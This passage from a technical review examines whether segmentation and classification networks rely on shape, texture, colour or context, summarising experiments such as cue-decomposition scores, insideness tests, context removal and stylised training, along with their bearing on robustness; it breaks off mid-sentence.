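Nobody can remove every cue except shape from real images, so Zhang and Mazurowski altered the training images in three real collections, chosen because the objects in each have similar shapes. They then tested the networks on unfamiliar images. For magnetic resonance (MRI) scans of breasts, the test images came from another manufacturer's scanner. For photographs of two fish species, they showed two related species. For computed tomography (CT) scans of lungs, they came from patients with COVID-19 pneumonia.

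Colour jitter changes an image's brightness, contrast and saturation, across the whole image or separately for the target and its surroundings. Style transfer replaces the textures. To add "decoys", the researchers pasted shuffled pieces of the target into the image without labelling them as target. The two kinds of crop distort the outline, one by enlarging a random piece of the image and the other by filling the missing area with a mirror image.

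| Change to training images | MRI: index | MRI: IoU, other scanner | Fish: index | Fish: IoU, other species | CT: index | CT: IoU, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.40 | 0.761 | 2.29 | 0.978 | 2.65 | 0.962 |
| Colour jitter | 3.73 | 0.820 | 4.01 | 0.990 | 2.95 | 0.962 |
| Separate colour jitter | 3.70 | 0.780 | 3.88 | 0.994 | 2.65 | 0.956 |
| Style transfer | 4.10 | 0.823 | 4.38 | 0.986 | 3.01 | 0.962 |
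| Decoys | 4.00 | 0.748 | 3.92 | 0.895 | 3.02 | 0.953 |
| Enlarged crops | 2.54 | 0.725 | 2.19 | 0.710 | 2.53 | 0.853 |
| Mirrored crops | 2.52 | 0.774 | 2.07 | 0.667 | 2.13 | 0.943 |

Changes that disturbed texture but preserved the outline raised the index in every case but one, and cropping always lowered it. Hermann and colleagues found that cropping had a similar effect in classifiers. Masks did not always improve when the index rose. With decoys, the index for fish rose from 2.29 to 3.92, but the IoU on familiar species fell from 0.998 to 0.865.

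All three networks trained without any of these changes have an index above the neutral value of 2. This seems to contradict the paper's title, *Convolutional Neural Networks Rarely Learn Shape for Semantic Segmentation*, but it may mean only that the tests on real images changed shape more severely than other features. The researchers replaced every texture in the polygon tests, whereas for real images they only added noise or switched to another scanner, species or illness. The fish network's IoU fell by just 0.02 on the new species. Rotating a scan, however, moves the whole body into a position that the network has never seen. Zhang and Mazurowski warn that the index can be misleading if the test images keep too much non-shape information, and that it can't be compared between tasks. The differences between rows for the same collection are therefore more informative than the values themselves.

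Little changed for the lungs, whichever texture-altering method Zhang and Mazurowski used. They suggest that texture is a good cue for lungs because lung tissue looks very different from its surroundings in every source of images. They also say that for brain tumours, a brightness threshold can be enough, and encouraging a network to use shape could make it worse.

### Repainted objects in photographs

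In *Trapped in texture bias?*, Theodoridis, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) ran a harsher test of texture on everyday photographs from the COCO dataset. They used style transfer from paintings to alter the whole image, only the objects or only the background. They then evaluated 68 trained models, most of them built on CNNs. Nearly all the models perform instance segmentation, which gives each object its own mask and class. They measured average precision, which rewards a model for finding each object, naming it and covering it with an accurate mask.

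| Repainted area | Precision kept, all objects | Precision kept, large objects |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 18% | 28% |
| Objects only | 47% | 56% |

Some of the loss comes from the repainting process rather than the new textures. Running the objects through the process at zero style strength already reduced precision to 72% of normal.

Restricting the paint to the objects restores a clear contour and a normal background. For large objects, the contour is probably more important, because repainting only the background barely affected the models' performance. Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that segmentation models use contours, some better than others. Yet the models still lost nearly half of their precision on large objects, even though the edge of the painted area exactly matched the edge of the object, which a person would notice at once.

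Two of the designs, BMask and BCNet, have special components for objects' boundaries, but they were no more robust to new textures than the standard designs they modify. A network can evidently get better at outlining objects without relying less on their texture.

### Inside or outside?

Because texture is a convenient cue, ordinary images rarely force a network to rely on outlines alone. Villalobos, Štih and colleagues (2021), in *Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?*, removed texture and object classes. Each of their images contains a single Jordan curve, a closed line that never crosses or touches itself, and the network has to label each pixel not on the curve as inside or outside. A small patch is not enough to determine the label, which depends on the whole curve. Memorising the answers is also infeasible, because more than 10<sup>47</sup> such curves are possible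 even in a 32-by-32 image.

Two simple algorithms solve the problem for any curve. The first draws a straight line, or ray, from a pixel to the edge of the image and counts how often it crosses the curve. An odd number means that the pixel is inside. A ray may also run along part of the curve without crossing it, so the count needs some care. If $X_{i,j}$ is 1 on the curve and 0 elsewhere, the sum

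$$\sum_{v \ge 0} X_{i,j+v}\, X_{i+1,j+v}$$

counts the places where both the ray's row and the row below it meet the curve. It is odd exactly when the number of true crossings is odd. For a plain rectangle, a ray from a point on the left passes through two walls, giving 2, and a ray from the middle passes through one, giving 1.

The second algorithm, colouring, starts at the border of the image, which is always outside the curve. At each step it marks the neighbours of outside pixels as outside, unless they lie on the curve. When there are no more pixels to mark, the remaining ones are inside or on the curve.

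Villalobos and colleagues proved that small networks can carry out both algorithms exactly. For an image *N* pixels wide, a CNN can add up a ray with about log₂ *N* layers of one filter each, if the spacing between the positions that a filter covers doubles from layer to layer. A further 3*N*/2 small filters, or 48 for a 32-pixel image, are enough to tell odd from even. Colouring needs only a recurrent network, which applies the same operation repeatedly to its own output. One version updates each pixel's state *h*, where 1 means outside, by the rule

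$$h^{t+1}_{i,j} = \sigma\Big(q\Big(\sum_{k \in \mathcal{N}_{i,j}} h^t_k - 5X_{i,j} - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_{i,j}$ is the pixel and its four neighbours, *q* is a large number, and σ turns large positive inputs into 1 and large negative ones into 0. A blank pixel with one outside neighbour gives 1 − 0 − ½, which is positive, so it is marked as outside. A pixel on the curve gives at most 5 − 5 − ½, which is negative, so it is never marked as outside and the colour can't spread through it.

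Training led to different solutions. Villalobos and colleagues generated several families of curves, including spirals, star-like outlines around a centre ("Polar") and rectangles with notches cut into them ("Digs"), with 95,000 training images for each. They trained several thousand networks per family, including U-Nets and CNNs with widely spaced filters. The best networks were very accurate on new curves from their training family but failed on other families. Training on both spirals and star-like outlines did not reliably improve results on the notched rectangles.

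The units inside one CNN suggest why. Some responded to pairs of close parallel lines, and others to the empty space at the centre of a spiral. These features correlate with "inside" or "outside" in the curves the network was trained on but don't define either, so it had learned a shortcut based entirely on contours. Even without texture to rely on, a network can fail to learn what makes a pixel inside or outside a curve.

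Training on photographs did not solve the problem. The researchers took DeepLabv3+, a leading segmentation network at the time that was already trained on PASCAL VOC, and retrained its last layer on spirals and star-like outlines. It segmented 36.6% of images from those families without an error, and 2.2% of the notched rectangles. This is weaker evidence than the failures of the other networks, because DeepLabv3+ did badly even on familiar families. The measure also counts an image as wrong if a single pixel is wrong, and the network made most of its mistakes near the curves, where its coarse internal grid is a handicap.

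Recurrent networks did learn a general solution when trained on small images. They are hard to train over many steps, and the colour needs many steps to spread across a large image. Villalobos and colleagues therefore trained them on small images of random curves, then ran them for more steps on full-sized images. The best training images were 14 pixels wide for a simple recurrent network and 18 for a more complex one. Trained at these widths, both networks segmented at least 80% of the 42-pixel images in every family without an error, although they had trained on none of those families. When they were trained on full-sized images instead, the figure was below 40% for spirals and notched rectangles. In the more complex network's output, the "outside" label spread step by step from the border and stopped at the curve, as in the colouring algorithm.

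When the researchers instead trained the simple network on the correct result of every step, it needed fewer than 1,000 examples to learn to segment over 99% of the images in any family. The network therefore had enough capacity for the task. Labels for each step left much less room for shortcuts than labels for the finished mask, which rewarded any rule that worked on the training curves.

### What a correct mask is evidence of

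Segmentation excludes one shortcut that classification allows. A classifier can identify a cow from the grass around it, but a segmentation network that detected only grass would label the wrong pixels as cow, and the loss would penalise each one. Accurate masks on new photographs therefore show that a network can locate the region belonging to a class and distinguish it from the other classes in the dataset, at least in photographs like those it trained on. Context may still influence which class it chooses.

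Accurate masks don't show that a network used shape to find the region. Zhang and Mazurowski trained one U-Net with shape alone and another with shape and singularity. Both had an IoU of 0.993 when all the cues were present, but when only shape remained, the first scored 0.967 and the second 0.589. The first result shows that a CNN can learn shape from pixel labels, but a high mIoU can't show that another network has done so. That requires tests that separate the cues, such as those on street scenes by Heinert and colleagues and in *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation* (2024).

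## Which cues do segmentation networks use in real scenes?

Zhang and Mazurowski controlled every cue in their polygon images, but a photograph of a street contains many cues at once. A sidewalk differs from a road in surface, colour, outline, place in the scene and the things that stand on it. In *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024) separated the cues in ordinary image collections and trained a different network on each kind of cue to measure how useful it was.

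### One network for each cue

Their main collection was Cityscapes, which contains photographs of streets in 50 mostly German cities and labels for 19 classes. They isolated the cues as follows:

- For shape with colour, they used edge-enhancing diffusion, which spreads colour along the edges in an image but not across them. After thousands of small steps, surfaces are smooth and the main contours remain.
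- For shape alone, an edge-detecting network turned each photograph into a map of contours.
- For texture with colour, they cut out the regions of each class and stitched the pieces into a mosaic. They then divided an image into random polygons, known as Voronoi cells, and filled each cell from one class's mosaic. A cell of car surface has no car outline and no road beneath it.
- For colour alone, they kept the photographs but restricted the network's filters to a single pixel, so it could not detect any pattern.

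All the networks started from random weights, because pretrained features could have introduced other cues. The CNN was a DeepLabV3 with a ResNet-18 backbone, and the transformer was a SegFormer of similar size. Mütze and colleagues repeated the experiment on scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator, and on PASCAL Context, a varied collection of indoor and outdoor photographs. The table gives the mIoU, in percent, on ordinary test images, or on greyscale copies for networks trained without colour.

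| Cues in training | Cityscapes, CNN | Cityscapes, transformer | CARLA, CNN | PASCAL Context, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cues | 65.2 | 66.4 | 75.7 | 45.5 |
| All cues, in greyscale | 64.2 | 64.5 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| Shape and colour | 42.2 | 50.5 | 61.5 | 31.3 |
| Shape, in greyscale | 27.9 | 39.0 | 37.1 | 25.8 |
| Texture and colour | 20.1 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 17.8 |
| Shape alone (edge maps) | 13.4 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 4.7 |
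| Colour of single pixels | 11.3 | not tested | 15.6 | 4.9 |

On Cityscapes, the CNN trained on shape and colour scored twice as high as the one trained on texture and colour, but 23 points below the one trained on all cues. Colour added almost nothing when shape and texture were both present.

Texture was much more useful in CARLA. The simulator covers its objects with a limited number of textures, so an object's texture often reveals its class. Other work suggests that training on simulated scenes leads networks to use texture. *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026) found that networks trained on real images had a higher shape bias than networks trained on synthetic ones.

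The transformer learned more than the CNN from most single cues, but the cues ranked in nearly the same order for both networks. This agrees with the evidence from classifiers that the training images matter more than the choice between convolution and attention.

### Boundaries and interiors

Mütze and colleagues also compared the shape and texture networks, both with colour, in different parts of the image. They counted a pixel as part of a boundary if a different class began within four pixels of it. The table shows the percentage of pixels that each network labelled correctly.

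| Collection | Interior, shape | Interior, texture | Boundary, shape | Boundary, texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 88.6 | 75.1 | 56.5 | 37.2 |
| CARLA | 82.6 | 89.8 | 70.4 | 47.9 |
| PASCAL Context | 56.5 | 40.0 | 38.8 | 26.0 |

The shape network was better at boundaries in all three collections, even in CARLA, where the texture network was better inside regions. Part of this advantage may come from the mosaics used to train the texture network. Their cells have straight sides and random neighbours, so the network never trained on the edge of a real car or person.

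In CARLA, the two networks complemented each other. A third network that learned how much weight to give each of them at every pixel reached an mIoU of 78.1%, slightly more than the CNN trained on all cues.

### The trouble with edge maps

People can recognise much of a street from an edge map. A CNN trained only on edge maps scored 13.4%, but it was tested on full photographs, which look very different. The low score may therefore reflect this mismatch rather than an inability to use contours.

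When Mütze and colleagues also turned the test photographs into edge maps, the network trained on edge maps scored 55.8%, which is 86% of the score with all cues. This was higher than the 48.5% that the shape-and-colour network scored on test images smoothed in the same way as its training images. Scores in the original test therefore depended on both how much a cue reveals about the classes and how well a network trained on that cue handles unfamiliar images.

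The researchers found a similar jump in CARLA when they replaced every texture with a grey checkerboard. A network trained on these scenes scored 27.0% on normal scenes and 62.0% on new checkerboard scenes.

How much colour helps also depends on the test images. Adding it to the smoothed Cityscapes training images raised the score on photographs from 27.9% to 42.2%, but the score on smoothed test images only from 45.0% to 48.5%. Most of colour's apparent benefit may come from making the training images more like the photographs.

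No such correction exists for texture. Smoothing a photograph or extracting its edges leaves every object in place, but a mosaic does not correspond to an original street scene. The texture network's 20.1% could be misleadingly low for the same reason as the 13.4%, so the experiment does not establish that shape is the more informative cue. Mütze and colleagues conclude that neither cue clearly dominates.

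The 55.8% shows that a CNN can segment streets quite well without surface texture, but it doesn't show that the CNN recognises each object by its outline. An edge map preserves the layout of the street as well as the outlines of its objects, so a network can learn that the region at the bottom is usually road. The edge detector is also a trained network, which has already separated many important contours from unimportant ones.

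A larger limitation of all these scores is that they do not measure which cues an ordinary network uses. A network trained on edge maps has to use contours, whereas one trained on photographs can also use other cues, like the U-Net that largely ignored a polygon's outline when texture was available. Identifying the cues a normally trained network uses requires testing it on altered images. Heinert and colleagues do this for segmentation, using images with reduced texture or reduced shape.

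### Removing the cars

In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) tested how normally trained networks use context. They erased one object from a photograph, filled the hole with plausible background and compared the segmentation of everything else before and after. Their segmentation network, UperNet with a ResNet-50, was trained on ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes.

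For an affected class *i* and a removed class *j*, their measure is

$$AR(i,j) = \frac{\text{images in which removing } j \text{ changes the IoU of } i \text{ by at least } \alpha}{\text{images that contain both } i \text{ and } j}$$

where α is a fixed threshold. Removing cars affected the road in 21% of cases and the sidewalk in 22%. In one example, the network labelled part of a road as sidewalk once the car had gone.

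The edit itself might have disrupted the segmentation, so Shetty and colleagues also left the car in place and erased a region of the same size and shape on the opposite side of the image. In the examples they show, the segmentation barely changed. Across the collection, removing an object also affected only particular classes, whereas editing errors would probably have affected many.

The measure includes improvements as well as damage. For instance, removing an armchair tended to improve the segmentation of other chairs and sofas, because there was less to confuse them with. But most changes made segmentation worse, and unedited photographs showed a similar pattern. The table shows the IoU for 258 photographs with cars and 149 without. The second network was also trained on images with objects removed.

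| Network | Road, with cars | Road, without cars | Sidewalk, with cars | Sidewalk, without cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Training with objects removed | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The additional training made the network much less sensitive to missing objects. The most influential removal now affected the road in 9% of cases and the sidewalk in 14%. However, the gap in road scores between photographs with and without cars shrank only from 0.18 to 0.14. Photographs without cars may be harder for other reasons too, for example because they show more country lanes and footpaths.

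These results seem to conflict with those of Shelhamer and colleagues, whose network lost less than four points when they blacked out the background. But they measured performance on objects such as cows and buses, which have distinctive surfaces and parts. A patch of asphalt could belong to a road or a sidewalk, so its surroundings are more useful for classifying it.

Classifiers can depend on context even more than segmentation networks do, because they don't have to locate anything. Shetty and colleagues tested one that recognised computer mice with an average precision of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. In more than 90% of the images with a mouse, it gave "mouse" a higher score after they erased the mouse than after they erased one of the other objects instead.

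### When is context legitimate evidence?

People also use context to recognise things, especially in blurred or low-resolution images, so Shetty and colleagues accept some dependence on it. In half of the relevant images, removing a plant changed the segmentation of its pot, often because the network relabelled the pot as a trash can. They call this dependence reasonable, since an empty pot looks rather like a trash can and the plant provided information that the remaining pixels do not.

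A road, in contrast, is still a road without cars. Its kerbs and markings normally remain visible, so a network that has learned what roads look like should be able to label it. Cars are still relevant, because what counts as a road depends partly on how people use it, and a car on an otherwise ambiguous strip of asphalt is good evidence that the strip is a road. But a network shouldn't need the car when the rest of the scene clearly identifies the road.

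The 21% figure doesn't distinguish between these cases because the study didn't ask people to label the edited images. Some of the changes may have occurred in scenes that people would also find confusing. A stricter test would include only edited images in which people can still tell the road from the sidewalk.

### New surfaces on familiar objects

Theodoridis and colleagues repainted objects instead of removing them, and found that the painting process itself reduces precision more for small objects than for large ones. For large objects, running the whole image through the process without a style left the instance segmentation models with 78% of their original precision, compared with 28% after full repainting, so most of the loss from repainting comes from the new textures. For small objects, the process alone left only 19%, so those results are weak evidence about texture.

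The models kept 63% of their precision on small objects when only the background was repainted. Theodoridis and colleagues take this as evidence that the models use context to find small objects. However, the models also kept 63% when the process was run without any style, which causes only slight distortion. If the models had recognised the surroundings, unrelated brush strokes should have done more harm. The loss may instead come from damage next to the objects' edges.

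YOLACT++, SOTR and SOLOv2, which have quite different designs, were the most robust to new textures. Deeper networks generally did better than shallower ones, and Swin transformers did better than CNNs of similar size. Pretraining on ImageNet made little difference. Models that started from random weights were at least as robust, so the texture preference of ImageNet classifiers cannot be the main reason segmentation models struggle with new textures. The cause could be the segmentation data or the architectures.

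Objects covered in brush strokes are rare outside experiments. In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make more realistic changes. They edited the colour or material of the largest object in a photograph, or the weather or artistic style of the whole scene, and kept the original outlines so that the correct masks still applied. They tested four CNNs, four transformers and five open-vocabulary models, which accept class names as text instead of using a fixed list. The table gives each group's average mIoU on Pascal-EA, their edited version of PASCAL VOC. The "no edit" column is for images that the generator reproduced without edits.

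| Type of network | No edit | Colour | Material | Weather | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNs | 75.7 | 71.9 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 64.6 |
| Transformers | 82.2 | 79.6 | 57.9 | 78.8 | 75.4 |
| Open-vocabulary models | 89.9 | 88.0 | 73.2 | 87.6 | 86.0 |

Of all the edits, changing an object's material lowered scores the most for all 13 networks. CNNs kept 60% of their score, transformers 70% and open-vocabulary models 81%. Yin and colleagues attribute the drop to sensitivity to texture, which is plausible because the object's outline stayed the same and changing only its colour did little harm. But a new material also changes how the surface reflects light and can alter contours inside the object. The differences between the groups also can't be attributed to architecture alone, because the newer models are often larger and trained on more data.

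Yin and colleagues' second collection, COCO-EA, has many more classes than their first. On it, the average over all networks fell from 43.9 to 39.2 with new materials, to 37.5 with new weather and to 35.6 with a new style. These results do not support their statement that material is the most damaging appearance change in general. Material was worse than colour in both collections, but not always worse than changes to the whole scene.

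They also moved objects within the image or shrank them. On Pascal-EA, the average fell from 72.8 to 69.5 at worst, and no type of network had a clear advantage. On COCO-EA, shrinking objects the most lowered the average from 23.6 to 20.1. This relative loss of 15% is larger than the 11% loss from new materials, so networks are not always insensitive to size and position.

Training on more varied images did not solve the problem with materials. Yin and colleagues tried four common ways of varying the training images for Mask2Former, one of the transformers. All four raised its score on the unedited images but lowered its score on new materials. CutMix, for example, raised the first score from 87.5 to 90.6 and lowered the second from 61.5 to 52.4.

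Two features of the test make the size of the material effect uncertain. The researchers used another segmentation network to find badly generated regions and excluded pixels where its error was unusually high or low. This may have removed some of the hardest pixels, which would make the networks look more robust than they are. Some edited objects may also no longer fit their original labels. A bus in a new colour is still a bus, but a horse made of stone is a statue, because living tissue is part of what makes something a horse. A network that does not label the statue as a horse may be applying a different definition of the class rather than failing to recognise the object.

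### The dispute over Segment Anything

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), released by Meta in 2023, outlines whatever object a user points to, without naming it. Because SAM is a vision transformer, it provides only indirect evidence about CNNs. Researchers disagree about whether it learned shape, though its training on more than a billion masks without class names might seem to encourage that.

Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Segment Anything Model*, claim that SAM follows texture rather than shape. They filled the silhouette of one object, such as an aeroplane, with one pattern and its surroundings with another, then added the outline of a different object, such as a bird. SAM's mask mostly followed the aeroplane. However, they show only a few pictures and report no overall scores. Both objects also have a shape. A change of pattern marks the aeroplane's boundary and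 a drawn line marks the bird's, so the test compares two ways of marking a boundary rather than shape with texture.

In *Quantifying the Limits of Segmentation Foundation Models*, Zhang, Konz and colleagues (2024) measured how easily a simple classifier could distinguish an object's surface from the area just outside it. SAM and two of its successors tended to make better masks when the surfaces were easier to tell apart, with an average rank correlation of 0.65. This correlation doesn't show whether the models used surface or outline, because an object that resembles its background also has a faint outline. In a second experiment, the researchers distorted both the shape and the texture of objects. SAM segmented the distorted objects better than the originals, apparently because they stood out more, so it seems to have relied more on contrast than on familiar shapes.

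Cohen, Meivar and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about SAM-2, a later version, in *TextureSAM* (2025). They tested it on 256 photographs in which people had marked the borders between textures. SAM-2 often split a textured region into its elements, and its mIoU was only 0.26. Further training on images with replaced textures raised this to 0.47. In *Decoupling Shape and Texture in SAM-2 via Controlled Texture Replacement* (2026), they report that similar training nearly doubled the mIoU on some aerial, satellite and metallographic images.

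They attribute the splitting to a shape bias, but their results suggest that the original SAM-2 divided regions more finely than the annotators did. When they merged all the pieces that overlapped a marked region, both versions scored 0.75 under the same settings, so the original had already found most of the borders between textures. If SAM-2 outlines each stone in a bed of gravel, that shows it treats each stone as one object, but not whether it found the stone by its contour or its surface.

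## Does greater reliance on shape make networks more robust?

Noise, rain and snow disturb surface detail in a photograph more than the shapes of the objects in it. A network that relies on shape should therefore lose less accuracy when an image is damaged. Geirhos and colleagues made this argument when they introduced Stylized-ImageNet, and it is the main practical reason for wanting networks to use shape. Later experiments confirmed that training on stylised images can make networks more robust, but cast doubt on whether reliance on shape is the reason.

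### Stylised training and its first results

Geirhos and colleagues distorted photographs with noise, reduced contrast and several kinds of filtering. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet kept more of its accuracy than an ordinary one under all of these distortions except blur, although it had trained on none of them. The researchers suggest that the network came to rely on sharp edges, which blur removes, because the paintings used for restyling contain a lot of fine detail.

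They also report results on two standard benchmarks. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet test photographs, including noise, blur, bad weather and JPEG compression. Object detection on PASCAL VOC requires a network to draw a box around each object and name it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Top-1 accuracy, ordinary photographs | ImageNet-C error score (lower is better) | Detection score (higher is better) |
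|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 76.1% | 76.7 | 70.7 |
| Stylised photographs | 60.2% | 77.3 | 70.6 |
| Both together | 74.6% | 69.3 | 74.0 |
| Both together, then ordinary photographs | 76.7% | 73.8 | 75.1 |

The network trained only on stylised photographs had a shape bias of 81% but did not improve on either benchmark. Its error score fell from 79.8 to 71.2 for Gaussian noise but rose from 74.7 to 88.8 for out-of-focus blur. Its lower accuracy on undamaged photographs also raises its error score, because the score includes mistakes it would have made without the damage.

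The improvements came from combining the two kinds of image, which lowered the error for 13 of the 15 corruptions. This could mean that some reliance on shape helps, or that networks benefit from more varied training images.

### Edge maps against paintings

Restyling a photograph as a painting makes its texture useless as a cue and adds variety to the training images. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two effects with edge maps, which preserve an object's contours but not its texture. If relying on shape makes networks robust, training on edge maps should improve robustness at least as much as training on the restyled photographs.

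Each network was a ResNet-18 trained on 20 ImageNet classes. All but the ordinary one trained first on one kind of altered image and then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. Every network reached about 87% accuracy on undamaged photographs. The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict pictures each network classified by shape and by texture, and its average accuracy on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions.

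| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

The network trained on edge maps gave more shape answers than the one trained on stylised photographs, but was less robust than the ordinary network. The most robust network gave only 22 shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues found a similar pattern with a ResNet-50, which scored 58.0% on corrupted images after ordinary training, 78.2% with stylised photographs and 52.2% with edge maps.

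Their argument depends partly on counting shape answers instead of using the usual ratio. By that ratio, the stylised network has a shape bias of 34 / (34 + 2), or 94%, and the edge-map network has one of 46 / (46 + 15), or 75%, so the less robust edge-map network is also less shape-biased. But the ratio doesn't support the claim that shape bias brings robustness either. Two other networks have ratios of 90% and 93% and are about six points less robust than the stylised one, while the blended images produced the most robust network, with a ratio of 63%.

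Variety in the training images explains the results better. Adding painting styles to the edge maps raised accuracy on corrupted images by almost ten points, and blending in the original photographs raised it by another seven. The two best kinds of training image vary widely in appearance but still resemble photographs. When Mummadi and colleagues varied the proportions of the blend, robustness fell if either the photograph or the stylised edge map dominated. Styles taken from other photographs in the same collection worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

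The experiment is limited because a network trained on thin, sharp lines may learn to look for exactly those lines. Blur erases them, and noise adds false ones. The poor result for edge maps shows that a preference for shape is not enough for robustness, but using shape in another way might still improve it.

Mummadi and colleagues also found that an ordinary network already contains features that still work on corrupted images. They froze all its filters and retrained only the numbers that scale and shift each feature map. Retraining these numbers on blurred images raised the network's accuracy on blurred images from 43.0% to 77.3%. Retraining them on stylised photographs roughly doubled how often it classified cue-conflict pictures by shape, from 63 to 130 of 400. The original network had apparently learned both corruption-resistant features and shape features but gave them little weight.

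### Forty-eight versions of ResNet-50

Other evidence linking shape bias to robustness came from comparing many trained networks. These comparisons often mix architectures, so an architecture that happens to be both shape-biased and robust can create a correlation by itself. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) avoided this problem in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* by comparing 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training.

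They tested the networks on four kinds of image: ordinary photographs, corrupted or unusually difficult photographs, renderings in other styles, such as sketches and cartoons, and adversarial examples. No single bias predicted performance on all four. The clearest pattern for shape bias was that more shape-biased networks scored lower on ordinary photographs.

Adversarially trained networks did best on changed renderings and adversarial examples when their shape bias was near 50%, but their shape bias also varied with the strength of the attacks used in training, so it may not be the cause. Among the other networks, shape bias correlated only with accuracy on changed renderings, and only moderately. Even that correlation is partly true by definition, because this group of tests includes Stylized-ImageNet.

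Gavrikov and Keuper also found that networks that could recognise a few images from high frequencies alone tended to do better on everything except adversarial examples. The effect levelled off quickly, and the best network recognised only 9% of these filtered images on average. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that networks become robust by ignoring fine detail.

The negative correlation between shape bias and ordinary accuracy depends on how researchers measure shape bias. Across 32 ResNet-50s, Kim and colleagues found a negative correlation when they used the cue-conflict images, but a positive one when they used their own test, REFINED-BIAS. These correlations are therefore weak evidence that shape bias makes a network less accurate.

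### Scoring what survives without each cue

Heinert and colleagues tested shape and texture separately, then combined the results into two scores. They used diffused images, which have smoothed surfaces, to test shape, and images of shuffled Voronoi cells to test texture.

Let $Q_O$, $Q_S$ and $Q_T$ be a network's performance on the original, diffused and Voronoi images. Performance means accuracy for classifiers and mIoU for segmentation networks. The cue-decomposition shape bias is

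$$S_{\text{cd}} = \frac{Q_S/s}{Q_S/s + Q_T/t}$$

where *s* and *t* are the averages of $Q_S$ and $Q_T$ over all the networks in the comparison. The cue-decomposition robustness is

$$R_{\text{cd}} = \frac{Q_S + Q_T}{2\,Q_O}$$

which is the average share of performance that survives when only one cue remains. ResNet-101, for example, scores 0.989 on the originals, 0.326 on the diffused images and 0.848 on the Voronoi images, so its robustness score is (0.326 + 0.848) / (2 × 0.989), or 0.59.

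A network's shape score depends on which other networks it is compared with, so adding or removing networks can change it. A large ConvNeXt recognises 83.8% of the diffused images and 96.9% of the Voronoi images, so it does better with texture. Its shape score is nonetheless 0.56, on the shape side of the neutral 0.5, because most of the other networks do much worse on the diffused images. Without the division by *s* and *t*, the score would be 0.838 / (0.838 + 0.969), or 0.46.

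Heinert and colleagues applied the scores to 43 classifiers and 23 segmentation networks, including CNNs and transformers. They measured how much performance each network kept under changes in contrast, two kinds of noise, and filters that remove high or low frequencies. The table shows how closely the ranking by each score matched the ranking by average robustness, where 1 is a perfect match. All the Voronoi images here had 32 cells.

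| Score | Classifiers | Segmentation, Cityscapes | Segmentation, ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-decomposition robustness | 0.951 | 0.473 | 0.479 |
| Performance on diffused images | 0.887 | 0.762 | 0.846 |
| Cue-conflict shape bias | 0.793 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Cue-decomposition shape bias | 0.707 | 0.672 | 0.649 |

Of the four measures, the best predictor of robustness in classifiers is one that is higher when a network uses both shape and texture, and the worst is the relative preference for shape. FLAVA, a model trained on images and text, has a shape score of 0.65 and ResNet-101 has one of 0.36, yet both keep about 67% of their accuracy when images are corrupted.

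Diffusion and shuffling both damage an image, so the score uses a network's tolerance of two kinds of damage to predict its tolerance of others. This makes the correlation of 0.951 less surprising. The score is useful for predicting how robust a network is, but it does little to explain why.

The order changes for segmentation, where performance on diffused images predicts robustness well and including performance on Voronoi images makes the prediction worse. Heinert and colleagues conclude that segmentation networks benefit mainly from the information they can extract from shape. However, architecture may explain much of this result. In the paper's main Cityscapes results, the three transformers have higher shape scores than the four CNNs (0.57–0.65 versus 0.37–0.48) and keep more of their performance (53–57% versus 40–43%). Among the CNNs, the one with the highest shape score is only the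 third most robust.

The type of damage also matters. On Cityscapes, performance on diffused images had a rank correlation of 0.90 with robustness to blur, but −0.13 with robustness to a filter that leaves only high frequencies. Diffusion removes fine detail, much as blur does, so performance on diffused images may be a poor predictor of robustness when coarse detail is lost instead.

### Restyling street scenes

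A stronger test is to change how a segmentation network is trained and see whether shape preference and robustness rise together. Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025) did this in *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness* with a CNN, DeepLabV3+, and a transformer, SegFormer. They divided each training image into random cells and gave each cell the style of a different painting. The textures then change abruptly at cell borders, which are unrelated to the objects, while the correct mask stays the same.

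The researchers measured robustness as the average mIoU on corrupted Cityscapes images, expressed as a percentage of the mIoU on the originals. The score rose from 27.1 to 53.9 for the CNN, with 16 cells per image, and from 32.5 to 57.8 for the transformer, with four. Restyling lowered mIoU on ordinary images, but only slightly when they restyled a quarter or half of the cells.

Training on restyled images also helped against adversarial attacks. The researchers used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel in one step in the direction that most increases the network's error. Restyling raised the share of accuracy that survived by up to 58%, or up to 61% when the attack targeted a particular wrong class. One-step attacks are relatively weak, so networks that resist them may still fail against attacks that refine the change over many steps. The CNNs that resisted best were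 trained on partly restyled images, although fully restyled images produced a stronger shape preference.

Hamscher and colleagues conclude that shape bias correlates with robustness to corruption in restyled networks. But two of their results show that the first can rise without the second:

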